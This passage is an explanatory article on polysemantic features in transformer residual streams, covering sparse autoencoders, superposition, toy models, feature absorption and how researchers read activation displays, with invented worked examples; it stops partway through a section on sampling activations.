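# Polysemantic features in the residual stream: learned directions that respond to different words in one sentence

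## What it means for a direction to respond to a word

In research on neural networks, a polysemantic feature is a learned direction in a model's internal vectors that responds to several concepts with no evident connection. Researchers first applied the term to single neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A researcher can see the same thing within one sentence by measuring a direction's value at every word and finding it high at two words that seem unrelated. This complicates interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a model does from its inner parts, because an explanation has to name the parts and a direction that responds to two things has no obvious name. Most of the evidence comes from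 small models with public weights and from a single tool, the sparse autoencoder, so it is uncertain how far the findings apply to the largest systems.

### The vector at a word

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For each position in the text, the model starts with an embedding, a vector (list of numbers) that it learned during training for the token at that position. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, this vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which changes it only by adding another vector to it. The running sum is the residual stream. Each position has its own sum, which contains 512 numbers in Pythia-70m, a very small open model that researchers often use for this work.

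Two kinds of component add to the residual stream. The MLP, or feedforward block, takes the vector at one position and computes an addition for that same position. Attention is the only component that carries information between positions, as *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the arithmetic. For a given position, an attention head multiplies the stream vector by a learned matrix to get a query. It uses two more learned matrices to compute a key and a value for that position and every earlier one. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The head then multiplies the weighted sum of the values by a fourth matrix and adds the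 result to the stream at the given position. Later positions get no weight, so in the phrase "A scared, winged creature", an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), attention can copy information about the fear and the wings into the vector at "creature", but it can't copy information about the creature into the vector at "scared".

The model also uses the vector to predict the next token. After the last layer, it multiplies the vector by an unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts these scores into probabilities. So by the end of the last layer, the vector at a word must contain information about what may follow the word. *ParaScopes* (2025) goes beyond the next token and tries to decode the model's next paragraph from the residual stream at a single point.

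Saying that a direction "responds to" a word is a simplification. The direction responds to the vector at that word's position, which combines information about the word, the text before it, and the model's prediction of what comes next. Two words may therefore produce the same response because of what precedes them or what is likely to follow them.

### Directions and sparse autoencoders

A direction is a fixed vector with as many entries as the residual stream vector. Its activation at a token is its dot product with the stream vector there, found by multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. The activation is large when the stream vector is long and points the same way as the direction, zero when the two are at right angles, and negative when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*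 (2026) defines a learned feature only as this dot product at one layer and one position. Any vector meets that definition, and there is no reason to think that most vectors represent anything, so researchers need some way to choose among them.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the most common way. It is a small separate network that researchers train on the vectors of a language model, usually those of one layer, to rebuild each vector from a few entries of a large dictionary. An entry of the dictionary is a feature, and it consists of an encoder vector *e*ᵢ, a bias *b*ᵢ and a decoder vector *d*ᵢ. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the middle of the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model of the company Anthropic. In their version the activation of feature *i* on a stream vector *x* is

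*f*ᵢ(*x*) = ReLU(*e*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

where ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. A negative bias thus acts as a threshold, and the feature stays silent until the dot product exceeds it. The SAE then rebuilds the vector as a constant *c* plus a weighted sum of decoder vectors:

*x̂* = *c* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢ

Training adjusts all these numbers to lower the following loss, averaged over a great many tokens:

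‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) ‖*d*ᵢ‖

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty includes the length ‖*d*ᵢ‖ because training could otherwise shrink every activation and lengthen every decoder vector to match, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. The dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues had about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 of them were active at any one token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the vectors.

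Many later SAEs drop the sparsity penalty and keep only the *K* largest activations. But the two current designs that *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) takes as representative still learn to reconstruct one token's vector at a time. No term in these losses measures meaning. If a feature that fires on two unrelated words helps to reconstruct vectors while keeping few features active, training will keep it.

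An SAE feature's encoder and decoder vectors can correspond to different words. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) treats the encoder vector as what reads from the stream and the decoder vector as what writes to it, and compares each with the model's vocabulary. In Llama-3.1-8B, the encoder vectors of many early-layer features line up with a coherent group of input tokens, but the share of such features becomes negligible after the first third of the layers. The share of features whose decoder vectors favour a coherent group of *output* tokens starts near zero and passes 50% at the last layer. In the Gemma 2 models, which use one matrix for both input and output tokens, the two shares follow much the same U-shaped curve across the layers. If a late-layer Llama feature fires on two dissimilar words, the connection between them may therefore be the next word the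 feature favours, which a reader who looks only at the highlighted words will miss.

*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that single tokens were enough to activate 76% of the features in an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. A minority of features did not respond to any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these features showed more interesting behaviour.

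### An invented example

The sentence and numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model's residual stream has only three dimensions and the text is "The judge peeled an orange", with one token per word. An SAE feature at some middle layer has the encoder vector (1, 2, −1) and bias −2.

| Token | Stream vector | Dot product with (1, 2, −1) | With the bias added | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
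| The | (1, 0, 1) | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| judge | (4, 0, −1) | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| peeled | (1, 1, 2) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| an | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| orange | (0, 3, 0) | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The direction's activations across the sentence are 0, 3, 0, 0 and 4. The sort of display researchers use would highlight only "judge" and "orange".

The two vectors that activate the feature are at right angles to each other. "Judge" gets most of its score from the first coordinate, while "orange" gets all of its score from the second. Both have a component along (1, 2, −1), and the activation depends only on that component. If the decoder vector is (0.4, 0.8, −0.4), the feature contributes (1.2, 2.4, −1.2) to the reconstruction at "judge" and (1.6, 3.2, −1.6) at "orange". These contributions have the same direction and differ only in length, so other features must supply whatever else distinguishes the two words in the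 reconstructed vectors.

### Coordinates, principal components and probes

There is little reason to expect each coordinate of the residual stream to have its own meaning. If we rotate the invented space a quarter turn about its third axis, (*x*, *y*, *z*) becomes (−*y*, *x*, *z*). The vector at "judge" is then (0, 4, −1), the one at "orange" is (−3, 0, 0), and the encoder vector is (−2, 1, −1). The first coordinate at "judge" changes from 4 to 0, but the dot products are still 5 and 6, so the activations are unchanged.

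A real transformer's stream can be rotated in the same way, because every component reads from the stream and writes to it through a matrix, and the matrices can be adjusted to compensate. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested this on a model trained with a form of normalisation that treats all directions alike. They generated a random rotation and applied it, or its inverse, to every matrix that touches the stream. The model's loss, initially about 3.02, barely changed. Separate training runs seem to produce such rotations on their own. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, took nine copies of Pythia-70m that differed only in their random seed and applied an SAE trained on one copy to the stream of another. The SAE reconstructed the vectors less accurately than a constant guess would. After McCann fitted a single rotation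 between the two streams, the same SAE came within 0.025 of the explained variance it reached on its own model (where 1 is perfect). The copies stored the same information along different axes. McCann did not test models above 10 billion parameters.

In trained models, certain coordinates of the residual stream do stand out, with values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage and colleagues found 20 to 60 such outliers among the 1,280 coordinates of a typical layer. They suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately and so treats the axes as special. The post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* supports this suspicion by reporting that the effect vanished in a model of 12 million parameters when plain gradient descent replaced Adam. The outliers therefore seem to be a by-product of how the optimizer computes its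 updates, and they don't justify treating each coordinate as a concept. Neurons are different because they are units inside an MLP block, which applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so a rotation would change what the block computes. For this reason, Ferrando and colleagues consider neurons more likely than arbitrary directions to mean something on their own. Much of what researchers know about polysemanticity concerns neurons, and applying it to the stream requires a separate argument.

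*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) compares an SAE feature with a coordinate of the residual stream. The feature fired almost only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the model's score for a following "s". The coordinate that best tracked apostrophes responded to different things at different strengths.

Principal components are a second ready-made choice. They are the directions along which the vectors vary most. Each is at right angles to all the others, so there can be no more of them than the stream has dimensions. Nearly all of them have a nonzero value at every token. An SAE can have many times more features than the stream has dimensions, at any angle to one another, and nearly all are zero at a given token. This suits text, because a corpus covers a vast number of concepts and any one sentence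 covers very few.

A linear probe starts with a concept. The researcher labels tokens or texts for its presence, then fits a single weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the concept as an input to a probe and an output of an SAE. They also distinguish a feature, which is a number that a network computes, from a concept, which is a quality that a text may or may not have. Much of the literature blurs this distinction. A probe is named before its direction is found, but the name can still be wrong. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, observe that a probe trained on politicians' names against other names cannot distinguish a direction for politicians from one for politics in general, and one trained against random tokens may find only a direction for people. An SAE feature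 is always named after its direction is learned, when somebody looks at the words that activate it and guesses what they share.

### Polysemantic, polysemous, superposed

A guess about what a feature represents is more likely to be wrong if one confuses facts about the feature with facts about the language. "Orange" is a polysemous word because it names both a fruit and a colour. A feature that fires on "orange" in both a recipe and a paint catalogue may simply represent the word, so this doesn't show that the feature itself has two meanings. Conversely, a feature can be polysemantic even if every word that triggers it has only one dictionary sense. One token can also belong to several features. Cunningham and colleagues found an apostrophe feature that ignored some apostrophes, and two other features that covered apostrophes in different contexts, such as "they'll" and "don't".

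Superposition is a hypothesis about the cause of polysemanticity. It holds that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, along directions that are not quite at right angles, so a reading along one direction picks up a little of others. Gurnee and colleagues call polysemanticity a consequence of superposition, and many writers use the two words interchangeably. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* objects that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition only one explanation of it. Bricken and colleagues give a small calculation that supports this. In their example, a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and the text contains one of four equally likely concepts, A to D, each of which determines the next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token correctly and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average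 loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron has the lower loss, although nothing is in superposition. This pressure toward polysemanticity comes from next-token prediction. SAEs train on squared error, where Bricken and colleagues do not expect it to apply in the same way.

Some researchers now doubt that superposition explains much. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata attributes the classic cases in image models to faulty architecture and weak tools, and thinks that most neurons in modern language models have one main function.

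### Two meanings or one

Part of that dispute is about whether the responses were ever unrelated. Cammarata's essay describes a *Titanic* neuron to which an automated tool attributed several other functions. In many of these cases the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it examined only the preceding text. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that contributes to the answers to questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, and the neuron adds the token "John" in both cases. An existing automated description of the neuron, based on the texts that activate it, does not mention the name.

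In other cases, the reader lacks the shared concept. A commenter on the superposition post imagines a researcher with little physics who studies a direction that tracks entropy. Its activation rises when a system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix, so the researcher labels it polysemantic. The post itself gives the example of a network that multiplies *x* by *y* by computing (*x* + *y*)²/4 − (*x* − *y*)²/4. A neuron that helps compute the first term will fire when either *x* or *y* is large, and it will seem to have two meanings to anyone who has not thought of the sum.

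These cases do not show that a hidden unity always exists. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) largely agree with Cammarata, but in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* they grant that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and add that the verdict can depend on what one counts as a single concept. With enough ingenuity, one can find something in common between almost any two words. Gurnee and colleagues meet the same ambiguity in their measurements. When a neuron fires on nearly every instance of a concept and on much else, it may be highly polysemantic, or the model may represent something more general than the concept they tested.

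In "The judge peeled an orange", the feature may have two meanings, one to do with courts and one to do with fruit. It may instead have a single meaning, since "judge" and "orange" are the only nouns in the sentence and both end in "ge". The table is compatible with all three readings, and so is any other single row of activations. Testing other words would help distinguish them. If the feature stands for courts and fruit, it should respond to "lawyer" and "lemon" but not "cage". If it stands for the spelling, it should respond only to "cage", and if it stands for nouns, it should respond to all three. The name of a feature, and any use somebody makes of it, depend on whether the two words show two meanings or one that the reader has failed to recognise.

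## Theory and synthetic data: why unrelated words can share a direction

The most common explanation of polysemantic directions is superposition. A space of 512 dimensions has at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, so a model that represents more concepts than that must give some of them overlapping directions. A two-dimensional example can show how overlap distorts the value read along a direction and how far a model can limit that distortion.

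### Five concepts in a plane

Suppose a model stores five concepts in a plane and gives each a vector of length 1, spaced evenly like the spokes of a wheel. Neighbouring vectors are 72 degrees apart, so their dot product is the cosine of 72 degrees, about 0.31. Vectors two places apart are at 144 degrees, with a dot product of about −0.81. If a token's vector contains only concept 1, at strength 5, its dot product with that concept's direction is 5. Its dot product with each neighbouring direction is 5 × 0.31, or about 1.5, even though neither of those concepts is present. Researchers call these false readings "interference".

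Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, give the general formula. If the token's vector *h* is a sum of concept directions *w*ⱼ, each multiplied by the strength *s*ⱼ of its concept, then a measurement along *v*ᵢ gives

*v*ᵢ · *h* = (*v*ᵢ · *w*ᵢ) *s*ᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (*v*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ) *s*ⱼ

plus a term for noise, which is zero in this example. The first term is the signal and the second is the interference.

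A negative bias followed by a ReLU, which an SAE feature also has, can remove much of the interference. The table shows the effect of a bias of −1.6 in two cases.

| Direction | Concept 1 at strength 5 | After bias and ReLU | Concepts 1 and 3, both at strength 5 | After bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 3.40 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.55 | 0 | 3.09 | 1.49 |
| 3 | −4.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
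| 4 | −4.05 | 0 | −2.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.55 | 0 | −2.50 | 0 |

When only concept 1 is present, the threshold removes the false readings on neighbouring directions, but it also lowers the reading on direction 1 from 5 to 3.4 and would hide any concept weaker than 1.6. Because the threshold is a fixed amount, it would not fully remove the false readings from a strong enough concept. At strength 10, concept 1 would produce a reading of 3.1 on its neighbours, and 1.5 would remain after subtracting the threshold.

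The second case is worse because concepts 1 and 3 are both present but read as zero, while concept 2, which is absent, reads as 1.5. Five times the first vector plus five times the third gives the same vector that concept 2 would produce alone at strength 3.1. This means no threshold or more elaborate decoder can determine whether the vector came from concepts 1 and 3 together or from concept 2 alone.

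A better arrangement of the five vectors would not help much. For *d* vectors of length 1 in *m* dimensions, the squared dot products between different vectors add up to at least *d*(*d* − *m*)/*m*, counting each pair twice. For five vectors in a plane, that minimum is 7.5, which the pentagon already reaches. Overlaps can be smaller in spaces with more dimensions. If Pythia-70m stored 16,384 concepts in its 512 dimensions, the same family of bounds would allow the largest overlap to be as small as 0.043. At that overlap, a concept at strength 5 would read as only 0.2 on its nearest neighbour. But with a hundred such concepts in one vector, and overlaps of random sign, the small errors would typically add up to about 2.2.

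### The toy models

Others had speculated about superposition before, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the account its present form by producing the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. They made up the data, so they knew the true concepts. Each input was a list of concept values, and each value was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network multiplied this list *x* by a matrix *W* to squeeze it into fewer dimensions, then tried to rebuild it as

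*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

Training minimised the squared error, with more weight on the concepts that the researchers had declared important.

With five concepts and two dimensions, what the network kept depended on how often the concepts occurred. When all of them were present in every input, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the two concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, in the pentagon described above. A version without the ReLU never kept more concepts than it had dimensions.

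Shi and colleagues work through an even smaller case that shows why rarity matters. Two concepts share a single dimension, one stored as +1 and the other as −1, and each is present independently with probability *p*. A ReLU on the number recovers the first concept, and a ReLU on its negative recovers the second. This fails only when both are present, because they cancel to zero and the decoder misses both. The expected error is 2*p*². If the model instead stores one concept and always reports the other as absent, the expected error is *p*. Sharing is therefore better whenever *p* is below one half, and for concepts that occur in 1% of inputs, its error is fifty times smaller.

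*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes how training divides the dimensions among the concepts. If all vectors have length 1, a concept's share is 1 divided by the sum of its vector's squared dot products with every vector, including itself. A concept with a dimension to itself has a share of 1, each member of an opposite pair has ½, and each member of the pentagon has ⅖. The shares can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. In the paper's toy model, the most important concepts get a whole dimension each, the least important get none, and those in between may share dimensions.

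Pairs of features that rarely occur together can share a direction with the least interference. These pairs often look unrelated to a reader, so superposition is a natural first guess when a direction responds to two words with nothing in common.

### Two words at two positions

Applying this to a single sentence requires an inference, since the toy models have no sentences or positions. Interference arises between concepts in the same token's vector. In "The judge peeled an orange", whatever the model stores about fruit at "orange" isn't in the vector at "judge", because attention only carries information forward. The model could therefore use one direction for courts at "judge" and for fruit at "orange" without the two adding together or cancelling, and the rest of each vector would still distinguish them. The harm from sharing a direction depends on how often the two concepts occur at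 the same token, not on how close the words are in a sentence.

A shared direction that is harmless at two nouns can become ambiguous at a later token when attention combines their contributions. Suppose that a head at the full stop gives a weight of one half to each noun and copies the shared direction unchanged. If the dot products are 5 at "judge" and 6 at "orange", the full stop receives 5.5 along that direction, and the separate contributions from courts and fruit cannot be recovered from this number alone.

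The arithmetic also limits what interference can explain. If a direction stands for fruit and responds to "judge" only through an overlap of 0.31, the concept at "judge" must be more than three times as strong as fruit is at "orange" for the two responses to be equal. With an overlap of 0.043, it must be 23 times as strong. A single overlap would produce a faint second response that rises and falls with some other concept. Two strong responses of similar size require either many overlaps that happen to add up or a different explanation.

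### Explanations that need no crowding

Some of the alternatives don't involve a shortage of dimensions. The simplest, given by Shi and colleagues, is rotation. If two neurons each represent one concept and the code is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both concepts, although the concept directions are still at right angles. This could account for mixed neurons and mixed coordinates of the residual stream. It is a poor explanation of a mixed SAE feature, because an SAE learns its own directions and could find the original two. If rotation were the only cause, some set of directions no larger than the number of dimensions would separate the words completely.

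The network mentioned earlier, which computes *xy* by subtracting (*x* − *y*)²/4 from (*x* + *y*)²/4, is another case without crowding, since it has two squared terms for two inputs. When *x* is 3 and *y* is 0, both terms equal 2.25 and cancel. When both inputs are 3, the terms are 9 and 0, and the output is 9. In a sentence, a mixed response of this origin should come with a second direction that responds to the same two words separately but not to a token that carries both properties equally. Someone who studied only the first direction would have no reason to look for the second.

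The direction may also stand for a single concept that the reader doesn't know, as in the entropy example. This is hard to rule out, but further cases can test any particular guess at the concept. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI safety, describes such a test for a neuron in an image model that responded to cats and to the fronts of cars. If the neuron stood for sleekness, other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets, should also have activated it, but researchers who ran experiments of this kind found that only cats and cars did. This result rules out sleekness and any other concept that also covers snakes and ferrets, but the neuron could still stand for a narrower one.

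Polysemanticity may also arise by chance. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough neurons for every concept. Because training starts from random weights, two concepts may start with their strongest connection to the same neuron, and training then strengthens both connections. Lecomte and colleagues find that either a penalty on activity or noise in the neurons can produce this outcome.

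A rough calculation shows how common such accidents could be. If each of *n* concepts starts at a random one of *m* neurons, any two share a neuron with probability 1/*m*, so the expected number of pairs sharing a neuron is *n*(*n* − 1)/(2*m*). For 256 concepts and 256 neurons, that is about 128 pairs. With 4,096 neurons, or sixteen per concept, it is still about 8. Not every pair would last, because two concepts can share a neuron without confusion only if one pushes it up and the other down.

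This account fits neurons better than SAE features. An SAE also starts from random weights and usually favours sparse activity, but its feature activations can't be negative, so one feature can't represent two concepts with opposite signs. A feature that stood for two concepts would also make the reconstruction of both worse. Where the account does apply, the pairing should be arbitrary, so a network trained from a different random start should pair "judge" with something other than "orange". A pairing based on a shared concept has some reason to recur.

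### A direction for the combination

Claflin (2026) proposes in *Feature Integration Spaces* that the mixing has a function, and that a model's activations encode both which concepts are present and how they combine. A neuron that responds to "late" and to "party" may be computing something about the two together, such as "fashionable", while "late" and "meeting" might produce "problematic". If this is right, the response at "party" should depend on whether "late" came before it, and the response to the pair should differ from the sum of the responses to each word alone.

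Claflin tested the idea on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, an open 3-billion-parameter model, by adding two components to an SAE with 50,000 features. One adds a weighted sum of the feature activations to the reconstruction. The other multiplies the activations of pairs of features, so it can represent effects that appear only when both are active. Training the SAE and both components together reduced the reconstruction error from 0.275 to 0.162. The reconstructions also disturbed the model's next-token predictions 51.9% less than the plain SAE's did.

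Most of this gain doesn't bear on the proposal. The weighted sum alone reduced the disturbance by 50.9%, and it treats each feature separately, whatever else is active. The component that multiplies pairs reduced it by 8.6% on its own. The gains show that the plain SAE missed something, but only a small part of that seems to concern pairs. Claflin also altered a single learned combination and found that this changed the scores of formal and emotional words non-additively (*p* = 0.027). That result is suggestive, but it rests mainly on one combination out of 7,500 in one model.

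### When the dictionary is too small

The mixing may also come from the dictionary instead of the model. An SAE with fewer features than there are concepts must leave some concepts out or merge them. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) works out when merging is the better choice, using three measures of an SAE. The rate *R* is the average number of active features, and the distortion *D* is the average squared error of the reconstruction. The polysemanticity *P* is the average feature score, where a feature's score is 1 minus the largest squared cosine between its vector and any concept direction. A feature scores 0 if it points along one concept and ½ if it points halfway between two concepts at right angles.

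Their first theorem concerns the lowest rate that any SAE can achieve while keeping *D* and *P* below chosen limits. Lowering the limit on *P* can't reduce this rate, because a stricter limit leaves fewer SAEs to choose from. The theorem needs no assumptions about the data, so it can't show how much the rate rises, if at all.

To calculate the cost, Mencattini and colleagues assume that the concept directions are at right angles, that each concept is either absent or present at strength 1, and that each feature reads and writes a plain sum of concepts. For a monosemantic SAE, every concept in the input then costs either one active feature or one unit of error, which gives

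*D* + *R* = the average number of concepts present

Suppose now that the best SAE with a rate of at most *k* is polysemantic, and that no monosemantic SAE reaches the same distortion at that rate. Any monosemantic SAE that does reach it must satisfy

*R* ≥ (average number of concepts present) − δ > *k*

where δ is the largest distortion a monosemantic SAE can have and still match the polysemantic one.

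In an invented example, concept A occurs alone in 1% of tokens, B alone in 3%, A and B together in 10%, and C alone in 20%. The best dictionary with two monosemantic features covers B and C. Its error is 0.11, because it misses A whenever A occurs, and its rate is 0.33. A dictionary with one feature for "A and B together" and another for C does better on both measures, with an error of 0.04 and a rate of 0.30. An SAE with monosemantic features would need a third feature to get its error that low, which would raise its rate to 0.44, the average number of concepts per token.

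Mencattini and colleagues derive the condition under which this particular merger pays when the dictionary has two features and both may be active:

*p*(AB) + *p*(ABC) > *p*(B) + *p*(BC)

Each term is the probability that exactly those concepts are present. The left side covers every token with both A and B, and the right side covers every token with B but not A. The condition therefore holds when A accompanies B more than half of the time. In the example, it does so in 10 of 13 cases. Mencattini and colleagues stress that whether merging helps depends on how often concepts occur together, not on whether they are correlated, and they give a case in which it helps at zero correlation.

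Superposition in the model works best for concepts that seldom occur in the same vector, while merging in a small dictionary helps with concepts that usually do. Courts and fruit occur at the same token less than half of the time, so the merging theory gives no reason to expect a feature for both. It predicts features that combine concepts that often occur together, such as a language and its typical subject matter. In the construction above, the merged feature fires only when both concepts are present. A real encoder vector for A plus B would also respond somewhat to A alone, and that response might exceed the threshold. The feature should then respond most strongly at tokens that carry both concepts and more weakly at tokens that carry only one. A larger dictionary with a looser limit on activity should be able to separate the two concepts.

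In a synthetic experiment, Mencattini and colleagues placed 20 concepts in six dimensions, with an average of about 0.6 concepts present per input. They trained SAEs that allowed between one and eight active features, penalized polysemanticity by different amounts, and repeated the runs with seven random seeds. Lower polysemanticity came with a higher rate or a higher error, as the theory predicts. This tradeoff appeared even though 20 directions can't all be at right angles in six dimensions, which breaks one of the main assumptions behind the formulas. In a smaller run with four concepts and three features, the SAE started out nearly monosemantic, and its features rotated into mixtures of concepts as training lowered the error.

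They then used the tradeoff to test measures of interpretability on SAEs trained on Gemma models, where nobody knows the true concepts. If one SAE is no worse than another in both rate and error, and better in at least one, a sound measure should rate it as more polysemantic. Of nine measures in common use, none clearly passed. The auto-interpretation score, which measures how well a written description of a feature lets a language model predict its activations, reversed this order in 89% of pairs for one type of SAE. However, the theorem concerns only the *best* SAE within each limit, and a badly trained SAE can be worse than another in rate, error and polysemanticity at once. A reversed pair may therefore mean only that one of the two SAEs was far from the best, not that the score is wrong.

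### Feature absorption

Enlarging the dictionary reduces the pressure to merge, but it makes another fault more common. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found that a feature for a general concept can fail to activate on particular words because a more specific feature represents that concept instead. They call this absorption. Their main example is a "starts with S" feature that doesn't activate on "short".

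Let *c*₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and *c*₂ the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. At "sand" the vector is *c*₁, and at "short" it is *c*₁ + *c*₂. The obvious dictionary has one feature for each direction, and both fire at "short". Chanin and colleagues compare it with a family of alternatives, controlled by a number δ between 0 and 1:

- Feature 1 has the encoder vector *c*₁ − δ*c*₂ and the decoder vector *c*₁.
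- Feature 2 has the encoder vector *c*₂ and the decoder vector *c*₂ + δ*c*₁.

At "sand", feature 1 has activation 1 and feature 2 has activation 0, whatever δ is. At "short", feature 1 has activation 1 − δ and feature 2 has activation 1. The reconstruction there is (1 − δ)*c*₁ + *c*₂ + δ*c*₁, which is *c*₁ + *c*₂ again. It is always perfect, so the reconstruction error doesn't favour any value of δ. The sparsity penalty does. If *p*₁₁ is the probability of both concepts and *p*₁₀ the probability of the general one alone, the average sum of activations is

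*p*₁₁(2 − δ) + *p*₁₀

This value is lowest at δ = 1, where the S feature does not activate on "short". With probabilities of 0.05 and 0.20, the value falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

The proof leaves out the lengths of the decoder vectors, which some SAEs include in the penalty. Including them weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it. The penalty at "short" becomes (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which still falls steadily from 2 to about 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1.

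Training gives the result the proof suggests. Chanin and colleagues built vectors from four concept directions at right angles to each other in 50 dimensions, then trained an SAE with four features on them. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When the second concept occurred only with the first, the first feature stopped firing wherever the second concept was present, and the second feature's decoder vector became a blend of the two concepts' directions. Neither superposition nor a small dictionary can be the cause, because the space had more dimensions than concepts and the SAE had a feature for each concept.

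The general feature may be only partly suppressed. When the strength of the general concept varied, its feature still fired at 0.22 alongside the specific one, compared with 1.00 on its own, and it switched off when the concept's strength dropped to 0.75. When the specific concept occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general feature fired at 0.67 on tokens that had both. A weak activation can therefore mean that another feature represents part of the concept, even when the concept is at full strength.

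The same pattern occurs in language models. In an SAE for an early layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, one feature fired on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where a feature for the word "short" fired instead. The "short" feature's decoder vector was only about a fifth as aligned with a linear probe for "starts with S" as the main feature's, but the feature fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount along the probe's direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "short" feature, the model got worse at naming the first letter of "short". When they first took the probe's direction out of the feature, removing the remainder had no significant effect, so the drop had come from the small component along that direction.

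Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds for Gemma and some for small Llama and Qwen models, and it was more frequent in wider and sparser SAEs. The count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and a single other feature dominates. It also stops at layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has moved the information about the letter to a later position.

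In an invented sentence such as "Sam sang a short song", an S feature with this gap would fire on "Sam", "sang" and "song" but not on "short". The three words share nothing that "short" lacks, so comparing them would not explain the gap. The "short" feature looks monosemantic because it fires on a single word, but its decoder vector writes both the word and its first letter. Absorption therefore produces polysemantic features that cannot be identified from a list of the words that activate them.

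### From invented concepts to real models

All these results on synthetic data depend on a list of true concepts that the researchers wrote. *P* can't be computed without such a list, and nobody has one for a language model. The experiments can show that a cause is sufficient to produce mixed features under stated conditions, but not how many of the mixed features in Gemma or Llama have that cause, because different causes can produce the same row of activations.

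Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over from their toy models to real networks. Their networks learned to copy their inputs, whereas a language model learns to predict the next token and can ignore whatever doesn't help. The geometry also changes with the set-up. Shi and colleagues report that a different loss produces one large group of overlapping directions instead of small shapes like the pentagon, and that concepts that occur together can form clusters and rings. In trained language models, some quantities vary along a curve and some concepts take up several dimensions. An SAE may spread such a concept over several features, and a toy model with one direction per concept can't represent that case.

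Shi and colleagues describe a toy model in which crowding makes the loss fall in proportion to 1/*m* as the width *m* grows, an exponent of 1. When they fitted open language models, they got an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. The match supports the idea that interference limits what these models store. But they measured interference in the matrix that scores the next token, and those measurements don't identify what causes the trend in the rest of the network.

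Absorption has the most direct support because Chanin and colleagues could check it in the models themselves, using spelling, which gives a correct answer for every token. Few other concepts give such answers, and for "judge" and "orange" somebody has to propose the shared concept before anyone can check it.

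## Observation: reading activations along ordinary text

Most guesses about what a feature stands for come from reading text that activates it. A researcher runs a large body of text through the model, records the feature's activation at every token, and colours the tokens accordingly. A feature may activate on only a few tokens in ten thousand, so researchers don't read the whole corpus. The display usually shows the ten or twenty passages with the highest activation, which can differ from the other passages that activate the feature.

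### Sampling every range

Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 tokens of a corpus, with activations between 0 and 10, and someone has sorted all the tokens by hand.

| Activation | Legal words | Fruit words | Other words | All firings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 6 to 8 | 54 | 5 | 1 | 60 |
| 4 to 6 | 70 | 90 | 10 | 170 |
| 2 to 4 | 60 | 200 | 40 | 300 |
| 0 to 2 | 50 | 150 | 250 | 450 |
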